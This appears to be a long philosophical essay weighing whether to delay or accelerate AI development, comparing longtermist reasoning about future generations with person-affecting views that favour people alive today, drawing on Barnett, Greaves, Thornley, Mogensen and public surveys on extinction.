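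Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, takes the worry that we can't predict the far future more seriously than many longtermists do. Experts on politics and economics sometimes forecast little better than chance. If societies are chaotic, tiny differences today could produce large ones later. It is also hard to find people who correctly predicted the effects of their choices even a few centuries ahead.

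Tarsney therefore built models in which influence fades. In the final version, according to Thornley's *Summary*, a funder can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries and gain 10,000 healthy years of life, or spend it on research to prevent a pandemic that would end civilisation. Each year in the far future, there is a probability r that some event makes the earlier choice irrelevant. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or, if the pandemic had ended civilisation, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive from elsewhere. On average, the research then makes a difference for 1/r years.

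If humanity spreads through space, the research is the better choice when r is below 0.000135, meaning that the difference lasts more than about 7,400 years on average. If humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, r has to be below 0.000000012, an average of more than 83 million years. Tarsney deliberately chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. With a more effective programme and a much larger population on Earth, the second threshold rises to 0.006, or about 170 years. He concludes that the problem is serious but not fatal. A tiny chance of an enormous future can still decide the result, and Thornley notes that many people distrust expected-value reasoning that depends on such chances.

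We can restate Barnett's first two replies in these terms. An AI that builds a civilisation after killing everyone makes the loss of the old one irrelevant almost at once, and an earlier rescue becomes irrelevant if humans are bound to lose control soon anyway. Tarsney's thresholds therefore suit Tremlett's bioweapon much better than an AI takeover. To apply the model to a takeover, a longtermist would have to estimate how long human control would last and how much better it would be than the alternative. Grilo suspects that the difference in value could become negligible with time. He also thinks that forecasts go out of date sooner when the world changes faster, so if AI made the economy grow ten times as fast, people who can now forecast a few decades ahead might manage only a few years.

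In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that most human actions have no large, lasting effect, and that very large effects are often so improbable that they add little to an action's expected value. Suppose the possible long-term effects of an action follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance that it saves more than 50 lives is then less than one in a million, and the chance that it saves billions is too small to matter.

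Thorstad allows that asteroid detection may be an exception. The US Congress funded a $70 million survey that has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. He calculates that the survey cost about $7 for each life it could be expected to save, even if the future holds only 10^13 lives. But he also assumes that such an asteroid strikes once in 6,000 centuries and has a one in a million chance of causing extinction, which would make the cost about $42,000. Malaria nets save a life for around $4,000, so the survey does better only if the future holds more than about 10^14 lives, which is Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate.

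A longtermist who wants to treat AI risk like asteroid risk has to guess how much a year's delay would lower the risk from AI. That is the most important number in the argument, and nobody has measured it. Astronomers, by contrast, know roughly how often asteroids strike and can count the ones they have found.

### Acting without a forecast

Barnett's advice to rely on foreseeable effects matches how people normally behave, but it is hard to justify. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, rejects the idea that the effects of an action die away like ripples on a pond. In her example, helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That delay can change which child they conceive later that day, and everything that child does is then a consequence of the help. The number of people affected grows with each generation.

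People also can't count on the good and bad effects to cancel out. If an action had 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, one kind would outnumber the other by about 80 on average. That difference could easily exceed the benefit to the old woman.

Still, the person helping has no reason to think that stopping is more likely to produce a future dictator than walking on. The two possibilities balance in expectation, so the person can decide based on the foreseeable benefit. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. James Lenman objects that a lack of evidence does not entitle anyone to treat two possibilities as equally likely. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour could give red a probability of one half by dividing the possibilities into red and not red, or a much lower probability by listing every colour. Greaves replies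 that the rule of treating possibilities as equally likely without evidence to favour either needs limits, but that people cannot reason without something like it.

Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for harder cases, where there are real arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Malaria nets save children, and that changes the size of the population for generations. The good or harm from that change could outweigh the nets' direct benefit. The arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few are not symmetrical, so there is no reason to treat them as equally strong. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects her distinction between these cases and easier ones, and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes.

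Delaying AI looks like one of the hard cases. More time for safety research might lead to better successors or lasting human control, while the powers needed to enforce a pause might lead to permanent tyranny. These possibilities have different causes, so they do not cancel out as the imagined dictators do. Barnett therefore needs another reason to leave out the far future. Guthmann complained that Barnett claims cluelessness about the harms while treating the benefits as guaranteed. That is only partly fair, because Barnett does count the deaths of everyone alive at the time of an AI catastrophe. He excludes the effects on people who would have come later.

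Greaves considers what people may do if they use a range of reasonable sets of probabilities instead of a single set. Under a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some other option does better on every set in the range. If some sets favour delay and others favour acceleration, both are permissible. Under a stricter rule, an option is ruled out if any other does better on at least one set, so neither delay nor acceleration would be permissible. The liberal rule supports Barnett's view that accelerating AI is morally acceptable, but it also permits a pause. To show that the near-term benefits should decide between the two, Barnett needs a reason to give special weight to the people who would receive those benefits.

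## Why existing people might count for more than possible people

A woman who dies of cancer in 2035 because a treatment came too late has lost years of life, but if humanity dies out and a woman who would have lived in 3035 is never born, it is hard to say who has lost anything. This is the main impartial reason for giving existing people more weight than possible people, and it does not depend on anyone's special ties to the living.

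The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) gives the example of Linda, the happy daughter whom Lucia and Leo would have had if they had met. They never met, and nobody is worse off as a result. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* describes a similar case from the philosopher John Broome, in which a couple decide not to have children because they expect to be happier without them. Many people think the couple do nothing wrong, and that the happiness their child would have had gives them no moral reason to have one.

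Two claims turn this intuition into a theory. The first is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because never existing would then have to be worse for that person, which makes little sense if there is no such person. If both claims are true, adding happy people does not make the world better.

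The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects this theory, but his *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* explains its appeal. Total utilitarianism could require everyone alive to accept a life barely worth living in exchange for a tiny increase in the chance that humanity lasts another billion years, while a person-affecting view allows them to refuse.

### Who counts during a ten-year delay

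Philosophers disagree about which people are merely possible. On presentism, only people alive now count. On necessitarianism, the people who count are those who will exist whatever we do. On actualism, everyone who will in fact exist counts, including people not yet born.

Suppose governments decide in 2026 whether to delay AI until 2036. A presentist considers how the delay would affect the 8.2 billion people alive now. A necessitarian also counts babies whose mothers are already pregnant. The UN projects about 130 million births a year, so these babies number roughly 100 million and add little more than 1% to the total. The necessitarian mostly excludes children conceived later, because the delay would change which children are born. Presentists and necessitarians should therefore both arrive at roughly the one-point rule.

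Actualism is less helpful because who counts as actual depends on what governments choose. If humanity survives, most people born after a delay to AI would owe their existence to the delay, while a different set of people would owe theirs to an immediate launch. On versions of actualism that treat a happy existence as a gain, each choice could therefore look right once governments had made it. Thornley notes that a strong form of the view can imply that we must create a person if we do create them, and must not if we don't, but governments can't use such advice before they have decided.

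The versions also differ in how they treat terrible futures. Suppose a hasty launch led to a dictatorship that tortured people born in the next century. A strict presentist would have to ignore their suffering, while an actualist would count it if it was actually going to happen.

### A delay changes who is born

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem is the best-known objection to person-affecting views. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, a country chooses between a reckless environmental policy and a responsible one. The policy affects when people conceive, so after a few generations the two futures contain entirely different people. People in the polluted future have worse lives than the other people would have had. But if their lives are still worth living, the reckless policy has not made any of them worse off, because without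 it they would not exist. Most people still think the country was wrong to choose the reckless policy.

AI policy raises the same problem. Suppose a rushed launch leaves humanity under a dull, mildly oppressive regime for a thousand years, while a careful one would have led to a free and happy society. Nobody born under the regime is worse off because of the rush. On a view that counts only harms to particular people, the rush can therefore be wrong only because of its effects on people alive at the time.

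The problem also weakens the case against delay. A child who dies in 2050 of a disease that earlier AI would have cured probably wouldn't have existed without the delay. If her short life was worth living, the delay didn't make her worse off. Anyone who wants to count her death against delay needs a broader view, which will also count some of the future people longtermists care about.

Many philosophers now accept the uncomfortable conclusion of what Thornley calls narrow person-affecting views, that it is permissible to create a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one. Parfit thought it should make no moral difference that a choice changes who is born. *Infinite utility* (2021) explains his No Difference View as advice to reason as if our acts did not change who is born. Wide person-affecting views follow similar reasoning. Christopher Meacham's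 *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* develops one that pairs people in one possible future with different people in another and compares how well the two people in each pair fare. A wide view condemns the reckless environmental policy without implying that a larger population is better.

However, wide views make it hard to keep the far future from outweighing the present. On these views, the absence of most future people after extinction still doesn't count, because they have no partners. But if humanity will survive either way, how well future people live matters. Suppose 10^14 people will live on Earth after us. A policy with a 1 in 10,000 chance of making all their lives 10% better is then worth about as much as a billion good lives, which is more than the roughly 600 million deaths during a ten-year delay. To keep such calculations out of AI policy, a defender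 of acceleration must either accept a narrow view or argue, as Barnett does, that nobody can predict such distant effects.

According to *Repugnance and replacement*, many consequentialist views, including many person-affecting ones, would in principle endorse killing humans against their will to make room for much happier beings. Two narrow views, presentism and narrow necessitarianism, would not, which gives them an advantage if AIs might replace people. Someone who supports faster AI for the sake of people alive today therefore has good reason to prefer one of these two views.

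### Miserable lives and happy lives

The view that adding people is morally neutral seems to imply that adding miserable people is neutral too, which almost nobody believes. Thornley imagines a woman, Nikita, who makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If the miserable people do not count, she acts wrongly, yet she seems to act rightly. Most defenders of person-affecting views therefore accept an asymmetry. They count extra people's misery as a reason not to create them, but do not count their happiness as a reason to create them.

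Holden Karnofsky's *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”* describes an alarming consequence of counting possible people's misery but not their happiness. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, writes the essay as a dialogue between his utilitarian and non-utilitarian sides. The utilitarian imagines a 99% chance that humanity's future contains 10^18 flourishing people and a 1% chance that it contains 10^18 people in a horrible dystopia. The 1% chance amounts to 10^16 expected miserable lives, over a million times the number of people alive today. If only the misery counts, possible people would still outweigh existing ones, and we should hope that humanity dies out.

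One defence of the asymmetry is that a miserable person can complain about having been created, while nobody exists to complain about not having been created. Theron Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* reports that many people find this a compelling way to think about wrongdoing. This defence explains why misery counts, but it doesn't stop the 10^16 complaints from outweighing everything else.

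A better defence lets happy lives make up for miserable ones without giving anyone a reason to create more people. The philosopher Johann Frick compares having children with making promises. People should keep the promises they make, but they have no duty to make promises just to keep them. Similarly, parents should make sure that any child they have will live well, but nobody has a duty to have a child. Thornley calls views of this kind "hard" if they permit creating good and bad lives together when the good ones are good enough, but never at the expense of people who already count. On a hard view, it is permissible for humanity to continue despite the risk of dystopia, but people alive today have no duty to make sacrifices for its survival.

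Arguing the non-utilitarian side, Karnofsky doesn't offer a theory like this, but he does give a strong counterexample. If extra happy lives always add value, a world of 10^18 people suffering horribly, plus enough people with mediocre lives, could be better than a world of 10^18 flourishing people. Arguing the utilitarian side, he admits that no theory of population gives satisfying answers in every case. A person-affecting view can therefore have strange implications and still be no worse than its rivals.

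### When new people arrive

Another problem for presentism is that the set of people alive keeps changing. A presentist government planning a ten-year delay in 2026 ignores the 1.3 billion children the UN expects to be born over the decade. By 2036 those who survive will make up about one in seven of the people alive, and the government will have to count them fully. They will be under ten, so they will be unlikely to die soon and will have most of their lives to lose if a launch fails. The government might therefore want to wait longer than it had planned, even though it has learned nothing new about AI. If it waits another ten years, it will face the same problem in 2046.

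Presentists can answer that parents' duties change in the same way. A couple who have not conceived owe nothing to the children they might have, but they owe a great deal to a child once she is born. This is a fair description of ordinary morality, but a less convincing basis for a ten-year plan, because the government knows in advance that it will come to care about the children born during it. The government could instead count everyone expected to be alive at the launch. But most of the new children would not exist without the delay, so it would be counting people whose existence depends on its choice.

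### Thornley's arguments

The non-identity problem does not trouble philosophers who are willing to accept the narrow verdict, so Thornley looks for cases they would find harder to accept. Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* aims to refute every view on which we may, but need not, create happy people when nothing else is at stake. Suppose you have these options, where higher numbers mean better lives and any number above zero means a life worth living:

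| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Create only Amy | 1 | never exists |
| Create only Bobby | never exists | 100 |
| Create both | 10 | 10 |

If you could create either Amy with welfare 1 or Bobby with welfare 100, but not both, a narrow view would permit either choice. Thornley argues that the view has no good answer once you can also create both with welfare 10. If you may still create only Amy, you may leave her at 1 when you could have raised her to 10 just by adding another person with a good life. If you may create both, you may cut Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to add someone with a mediocre life. If you must create only Bobby, then adding an option you must not choose has made it wrong to create only Amy, which was permissible before. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, then switched to blueberry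 when the waiter returned to say there was also cherry.

The best reply is to accept the pie-like result. Once you can create both people, leaving Amy at 1 harms her, because she could have had 10. Creating both harms Bobby, while creating only Bobby harms nobody. A diner has no such reason to switch pies. Thornley objects that you would be switching to Bobby for Amy's sake, although Amy would then lose a good life. Defenders can answer that the aim is to avoid giving anyone a complaint, not to do what is best for Amy. But they must then accept that it can be wrong to create someone because of the complaint that person would have, even if the person would have been glad to exist.

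Wide views let you create only Bobby from the start. Thornley tests these views with two levers. Pulling the first creates Amy with welfare 1, and pulling the second prevents Bobby from existing with welfare 100. If you must pull both levers or neither, a wide view forbids pulling them. If the levers are separate, you could create Amy first and then decide whether to pull the second lever. If you must not pull it, you have a duty to create a happy person, which person-affecting views were supposed to rule out. If you may pull it, you can bring about the same outcome that was forbidden when you had to pull both or neither, in which Amy exists and Bobby doesn't.

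Defenders of wide views can say that it is wrong to create Amy while planning to prevent Bobby, because someone who does this chooses the worse life over the better one. But once Amy exists, nobody can replace her with Bobby, and the only question left is whether to add another person. Thornley finds it implausible that the morality of having a child should depend on whether the parents could have had a happier one years earlier. People who already think past promises affect present duties may find this less strange.

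In the fission paper, Thornley argues against the idea that it matters whether a future life belongs to someone who already exists. He uses Parfit's cases in which one person splits into two. For example, surgeons might transplant each half of a man's brain into a new body, and both people might wake up remembering his life. If both count as him, giving him thousands of happy successors might count as an enormous benefit to an existing person, and the rest of us might have to make great sacrifices to provide it. If they count as new people, their happiness matters less, and that difference depends on a question about identity that may have no real answer. A defender could reply that ethics works well enough without settling such bizarre cases. That reply would be weaker in a future with digital minds, which could presumably copy themselves.

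If Thornley is right, we sometimes have a duty to create happy people, and the loss of future generations is an additional reason to prevent extinction. We would still not know how strong that reason is. Thornley says that rejecting person-affecting views does not immediately commit anyone to preferring a tiny cut in extinction risk to saving a child from malaria. The longtermist conclusion about AI also requires accepting that the value of future lives keeps adding up without limit.

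### Barnett's position and mixed views

Barnett rejects that kind of adding up, but he does not hold a pure person-affecting view. He thinks we should usually do what benefits the billions of people alive today "or people who will soon exist". He is more of an impartial utilitarian about later generations, and he doesn't much mind whether they are human. He can therefore treat an AI catastrophe as a disaster for the living while doubting that a future run by AI would be worse than one run by people.

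Barnett's main objection to the longtermist calculation is that it makes billions of real people a "rounding error". He argues that if more than 10^23 possible people each have significant weight, they will outweigh the living whatever else is at stake. He calls this a ghastly moral stance and says he would reject it even if he thought acceleration was more dangerous than he does. He also admits that his case for acceleration depends in large part on the risk being low.

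The phrase "rounding error" is a little unfair to longtermists, who give each living person the same weight as anyone else. A single patient is also a rounding error among eight billion people, but we do not conclude that public health officials consider her worthless. Barnett needs a reason to treat possible people differently from other large groups, and one is the idea that nobody loses by never being born. But this idea does not fully fit his own view, since most of the people who will soon exist are merely possible too.

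Many people would rather give some weight to both existing and possible people. The simplest method is to count each possible person as a fraction of an existing one, but the fraction would have to be tiny to change the conclusion. Barnett rejects a delay that would lose about 600 million lives over ten years and lower extinction risk by one percentage point. If there will be 10^14 future people, anyone who gives each of them more than about a 2,000th of the weight of an existing person should accept that delay.

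Another method is to limit how much the future can count in total. Karnofsky's non-utilitarian side suggests that extra lives might matter up to some point and then matter less. If the loss of all future generations counted as much as the deaths of everyone alive today, extinction would be twice as bad as the one-point rule assumes, and a delay would need to cut the risk by only half as much to be worthwhile. The delay Barnett refuses would become worthwhile if the future counted for more than about six and a half times the present population. Such a limit keeps the future from swamping the present, but nobody has a good argument for setting it at any particular level. Karnofsky's utilitarian side would also object that if one future life has value, the next should have as much.

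People who are unsure which moral theory is right can divide their resources between theories. If Karnofsky had $1 billion to spend and these were the only arguments for working on extinction risk, he would put a sizeable share into it, but probably less than half. Governments can divide a research budget this way, but they can't divide the decision to launch or delay superintelligence.

One way to look for a compromise between the theories is to imagine that each has delegates in a parliament. Delegates for existing people would care most about avoiding long delays, while delegates for the far future would care about every reduction in risk. Both could support safety work that does not postpone the launch. They might also agree on a moderate pause, because in Bostrom's timing model, waiting a few years past the best date for existing people would make those people only slightly worse off.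 They would find it much harder to agree on a fifty-year delay.

### Whether the living want humanity to continue

Even a strict person-affecting view might give humanity's future great weight if existing people care about it. Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that they care about it more than they realise. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile. Neither case shortens the reader's own life, yet Scheffler thinks many of us would lose motivation, because much of what we do makes sense only as part of something that will continue after us. For example, the search for a cure for cancer might take longer than a researcher's lifetime.

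If he is right, extinction would harm living people by defeating many of the projects they care about, as well as by cutting their lives short. However, his examples depend partly on people knowing what is coming. A sudden AI catastrophe would leave nobody time to despair, and a small risk of one probably wouldn't stop cancer researchers from going to work. The harm would mainly be that people didn't get what they wanted, rather than that they felt bad. People who lived very long might also depend less on successors, because they could finish more of their projects themselves.

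This difference between feelings and wishes was central to the LessWrong dispute over Bostrom's paper. Habryka argued that people care about what happens after they die, citing government plans to contain nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on amenities for people alive now and often leave debts to their successors.

Barnett argued that welfare and preferences lead to much the same conclusion, because most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. He accepted that they also care somewhat about humanity's future, but said this concern would have to be very strong to outweigh their interest in whether they get Alzheimer's disease or their parents die. His evidence includes falling birth rates, which tell us little about this. A couple can stop at one child and still badly want humanity to survive, since their decision won't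 affect whether it does. Habryka's better point was that caring less about the future is very different from not caring at all. Concern for the future can change the best launch date even if it doesn't outweigh every personal concern.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Participants who chose the second difference were judging extinction to be uniquely bad, since only extinction ends humanity's future.

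Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, humanity would have a very long and much happier future unless it died out.

| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
|---|---|---|
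| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very long, happy future | 77% | 67% |

Oxford students gave similar answers. In the basic version, 37% found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 77% in the version where the future would be happy. Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the figures were 86% and 95%.

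Barnett reasonably cites the basic result as evidence that most people are not longtermists, but Schubert and colleagues warn that the answers may not reflect people's considered views, because many participants seem not to have thought about the long term until prompted. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. On the other hand, the happy-future version described a paradise, which few people expect. In a separate American sample, the average participant thought the future would be only slightly better than the present.

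The basic answer is also compatible with considerable concern for the future. Suppose someone adds up the deaths and then adds a further loss for humanity's future. They will think the first 80% of deaths is the greater loss as long as they consider the lost future less bad than killing 60% of the world's population, or about 4.9 billion people. Someone just below that limit would not find extinction uniquely bad, but would accept a delay that cut the risk by less than two thirds of the amount the one-point rule requires. The experiment therefore counts against overwhelming concern for the future, but not against enough concern to affect policy.

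More recent surveys also found that people care about extinction but seldom rank it first. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China. Between 66% and 70% said it would be bad if humans died out in the next hundred years, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. The main reasons for calling it bad included the loss of human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. When asked about extinction risk alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing it should be society's very highest priority. But when another American group ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

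The median American in Coleman and colleagues' first survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. These answers suggest that the public would not give up everything else for a small cut in the risk. They don't show how much risk people would accept for longer lives, because nobody asked them about that trade.

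Most Americans favour slower AI development. Some may be thinking mainly of jobs or scams, and people might answer differently if they expected faster AI to save a sick parent. But anyone who wants to speed up AI for the sake of people alive today has to account for the many who don't want that.

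## Partiality, choice and the right to take risks for others

Everyone who argues for faster AI on behalf of people alive today is one of those people, and so are their parents and friends. Critics therefore suspect favouritism. They think people should ethically ignore whose interests are at stake, so when someone is born matters no more than where. On this view, someone who puts their own generation first resembles an official who gives jobs to relatives.

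In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen notes that many moral philosophers, including opponents of utilitarianism, reject favouring earlier generations. Simon Caney argues that when people live does not affect how pressing their needs are. John Rawls saw no grounds for counting well-being less just because it comes later.

### Barnett's reply

Barnett answered the charge twice on 25 April 2024. In his quick take, he accepted that many people think his concern for the living is arbitrary, but said morality itself is arbitrary. In a comment on Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), a LessWrong post against government control of AI, he wrote that "morality is allowed to be partial. Morality is whatever we want it to be." He added that he had no strong urge to sacrifice everyone he knew and loved to make the human species slightly more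 likely to survive.

Someone who loves their family could favor either speeding up AI or slowing it down. Under the same post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would raise the chance of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. He thought this would justify a pause even for the sake of an elderly relative with cancer. That goes too far if the relative will probably die within the year, but his reasoning holds for anyone whose chance of dying that year is below 10%.

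Barnett replied that he put the probability of catastrophe at not much more than 10%, so hardly any measure could help that much. Both men accepted a version of the one-point rule for someone who mostly cares about the living, with a threshold of 0.7 points a year based on the pre-pandemic death rate. They disagreed about the danger and the value of a pause, rather than about whether people may favour those they love.

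Barnett's reply also moves quickly from the people he knows to everyone alive, nearly all of whom are strangers to him. Suppose two 25-year-old brothers care only about themselves and their grandmother, who is in her early eighties. She has a 5% chance of dying in the next year and each of them has a 0.2% chance, an average of 1.8%. If AI could prevent all those deaths, the brothers should accept a delay only if it lowered the risk from AI by more than 1.8 percentage points for each year of delay. After her death, the threshold would fall to 0.2 points. If people cared only about their families, each household would therefore favour its own AI policy and change it whenever a relative died. To defend a single policy for the world, Barnett has to care about billions of people he will never meet, which is much closer to impartial ethics than to favouring friends.

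### Loyalty to living people or to the species

Barnett's second reply is that many of his critics are partial too, because they favour the human species. If people depart from equal concern for everyone, he sees little sense in favouring the species over the current generation, or even over themselves. When a critic said his views sounded like a film villain's monologue, he asked whether it was more villainous to sacrifice everyone alive to preserve the species or to save the living at some risk to the species' values.

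He also considered the view that morality is an agreement for mutual advantage. On that view, people today would gain little from an alliance with unborn descendants, who cannot do anything for them. Future AIs would make better allies because they will probably be far more powerful than any biological human. Barnett does not hold this view himself, and regards morality mostly as an expression of his own preferences.

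The reply works against someone who favours humanity but condemns favouring the living. It doesn't work against someone who rejects both kinds of partiality, because they can agree that people who favour humanity are biased too.

It is also unclear how many of Barnett's critics are loyal to the species as such. He polled his Twitter followers about admitting immigrants through a portal from another universe. Early results showed far more willingness to admit humans much like us than to admit people who looked human but cared only about their families, or only about making paperclips. He took this as a sign of partiality towards humanity. A critic on the forum replied that he would be almost as happy with aliens who had something like our morality and altruism, but differed from us in nearly every other way, as with ordinary humans. He would much prefer those aliens to humans who ultimately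 cared only about paperclips.

That critic was loyal to beings who care about others, whatever their species. Barnett thought it irrational to expect AIs to be less thoughtful or ethical than evolved beings. This disagreement is about how AIs will behave, so evidence could help settle it.

Barnett says it is wrong to care more about preserving the species in the abstract than about preserving the people who are alive. Most longtermists could agree, because they also care about individuals, including the 10^14 or more who might live later. The disagreement is over how much weight to give people who exist and people who might exist, and appealing to loyalty cannot settle it.

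### What "choice" can mean

Barnett says that morality is whatever we want it to be. He could mean that moral facts don't exist, that morality permits special concern for some people, or that decent people may choose among several moral aims. These ideas come from different philosophers and would support his argument in different ways.

J. L. Mackie began *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) by denying that there are objective values. He thought ordinary moral talk mistakenly assumes that such values exist, so people have to decide which rules to live by. If he was right, Barnett's critics cannot object that favouring the living gets a moral fact wrong, and Barnett cannot make the same objection to longtermists. Mackie's view also gives nobody a reason to prefer one set of values to another.

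Bernard Williams and Samuel Scheffler defended special concern in ways that people who believe in moral facts can accept. Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger and chooses his wife. He thought the man should not first have to work out whether morality allows this. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Scheffler proposed that people may give their own interests some multiple of the weight they give other people's.

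This would show that Barnett is permitted to care more about the living, but not that anyone else must. The permission would also no longer apply once enough was at stake for others. For example, if 10^14 future lives were at stake, someone would have to count each living person nearly 2,000 times as much as a future one to refuse a ten-year delay that lowered extinction risk by one percentage point.

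Shelly Kagan pointed out a further problem for Scheffler's proposal. If people may give their own interests extra weight, they might also be allowed to harm strangers for their own benefit, unless a separate rule forbids it. Defenders of acceleration face this problem because a failed launch would kill people who never wanted to take the risk.

Lukas Gloor's *Population Ethics Without Axiology* argues for a more limited freedom to choose. Gloor denies that any axiology, or theory of what is valuable in itself, is objectively true. He divides morality into minimal morality ("don't be a jerk"), which requires everyone to respect other people's interests and goals, and ambitious morality, which is for people who want to do the most altruistic thing they can. Gloor thinks ambitious morality has several defensible forms, just as athletic fitness means different things to sprinters and marathon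 runners. One altruist might help only people who exist or will exist anyway, while another might work to create people who would be glad to be alive.

Gloor imagines possible people addressing their potential creators in court. They can complain about being created carelessly, for example in poor conditions that the creator could easily have improved. Minimal morality requires everyone to take such complaints seriously. Possible people can also appeal for a chance to exist, but only someone who has chosen to help possible people needs to grant that appeal.

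On this view, Barnett may devote himself to the living and a longtermist to the future, but each must still respect everyone else's interests. Gloor advises longtermists to ask how much other people care about the far future, since he does not think philosophy alone can settle for everyone how much it matters. He admits that the limits of minimal morality are fuzzy. This is a serious gap for AI policy, because people could die as a result of either a rushed launch or a long delay.

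### Testing the appeal to choice

Barnett's reply may answer the charge that he is mistaken, but it gives nobody else a reason to share his choice, and a longtermist can just as well choose differently. To persuade people, he has to show them that faster AI serves something they already value. In 2026, he reminded LessWrong readers that the people a pause would harm include them and their parents. One reader replied that many people there were already deeply afraid that AI might kill their families. Both appealed to love for the same people, so their disagreement was again about how dangerous AI is.

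Barnett defends his concern for the living by saying that all morality is arbitrary, and in the same quick take he calls the preference for human values over AI values largely arbitrary and baseless. He can avoid a contradiction because he adds that this preference is baseless "from an impartial moral perspective". But then his criticism matters only to people who want to be impartial, and anyone else can say that they choose humanity, just as he chooses the living.

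The reply also seems to justify much worse preferences. A critic could use Barnett's own "North American values" test against him by replacing "people alive today" with "my nation" or "my race". If morality is whatever people want, a government could defend risking everyone else's lives to cure its own citizens by saying that it had chosen to value only them.

Mackie's view alone does not rule this out, although someone who holds it can oppose racism as strongly as anyone else. Supporters of special concern can answer that some relationships, such as being someone's parent, give people reasons to care more, while sharing a skin colour does not. Gloor can answer that the government would violate minimal morality. Barnett's preference is also much less exclusive than a racist's, since it includes every living person. Each of these answers relies on a limit to what people may choose, so anyone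 who gives one is no longer claiming that morality can be anything at all.

People who deny moral facts can still ask whether their values fit together and whether they would keep them after thinking harder. Barnett, for example, would not cure ageing if this raised the probability of extinction by something like 40 percentage points, and he would refuse a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. If the cure would give everyone 1,400 years of life instead of 40, someone who cared only about the living would accept the 40-point risk, because a 60% chance of 1,400 years gives 840 years on average.

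To refuse the gamble, Barnett would have to value humanity's future at least 1.4 times as much as the extended lives of everyone now alive. To refuse the ten-year delay as well, he would have to value it less than about six and a half times as much. Any value in that range makes the two refusals consistent, though a dislike of gambling with so many lives could also explain the first. His preference therefore passes this test, but the test also shows that a moderate concern for the future can strongly influence his decisions.

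### How much less distant people may count

Many economists discount future people's well-being at a yearly rate, δ. Mogensen asks whether special concern for relatives could justify this. The next generation is our children, and later generations are more and more distantly related to us, so perhaps it is permissible to care a little less about each generation than about the one before it.

Nobody is closely related to most of the next generation, so Mogensen considers the reasons that all living people might have as a group. He imagines that Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and that the two women can save exactly two of them by working together. Neither woman has a personal reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save both children. In the same way, everyone alive might together have more reason to care about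 the next generation than about later ones. Mogensen mentions AI risk as a problem suited to this reasoning.

That would give Barnett a reason the whole world could share for favouring the near future. But Mogensen argues that our descendants should never count for less than unrelated people alive today. He imagines discovering such people on another planet, since everyone on Earth belongs to the group. At a constant δ of 1.5% a year, a person living 500 years from now would count for 1/1,710 as much as one of us. Mogensen thinks that would require excessive clan loyalty, and suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500.

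Even with this limit, the far future still matters a great deal if possible people count at all. If each of 10^14 future people counted for 1/500 of a living person, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth two billion present lives, more than three times the 600 million deaths during a ten-year delay. Mogensen himself concludes that people today may have to make very great sacrifices for later generations. He also thinks a generation may favour itself over its descendants but does not have to, so this kind of partiality would permit a government either to wait or to hurry.

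Derek Parfit objected that special relationships make no difference when someone inflicts grave harm. Mogensen disagrees. You may be permitted to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but this is much harder to justify if the one is your own child. The example shows that a close relationship can make harming someone worse, but not that parents may endanger other people's children to save their own.

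In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Stefan Riedener agrees that family ties are not enough to defeat the longtermist argument. People have duties to strangers too, and the chance to help a quadrillion strangers would outweigh almost anything else. So he looks for reasons to care less about people in the far future than about strangers alive today.

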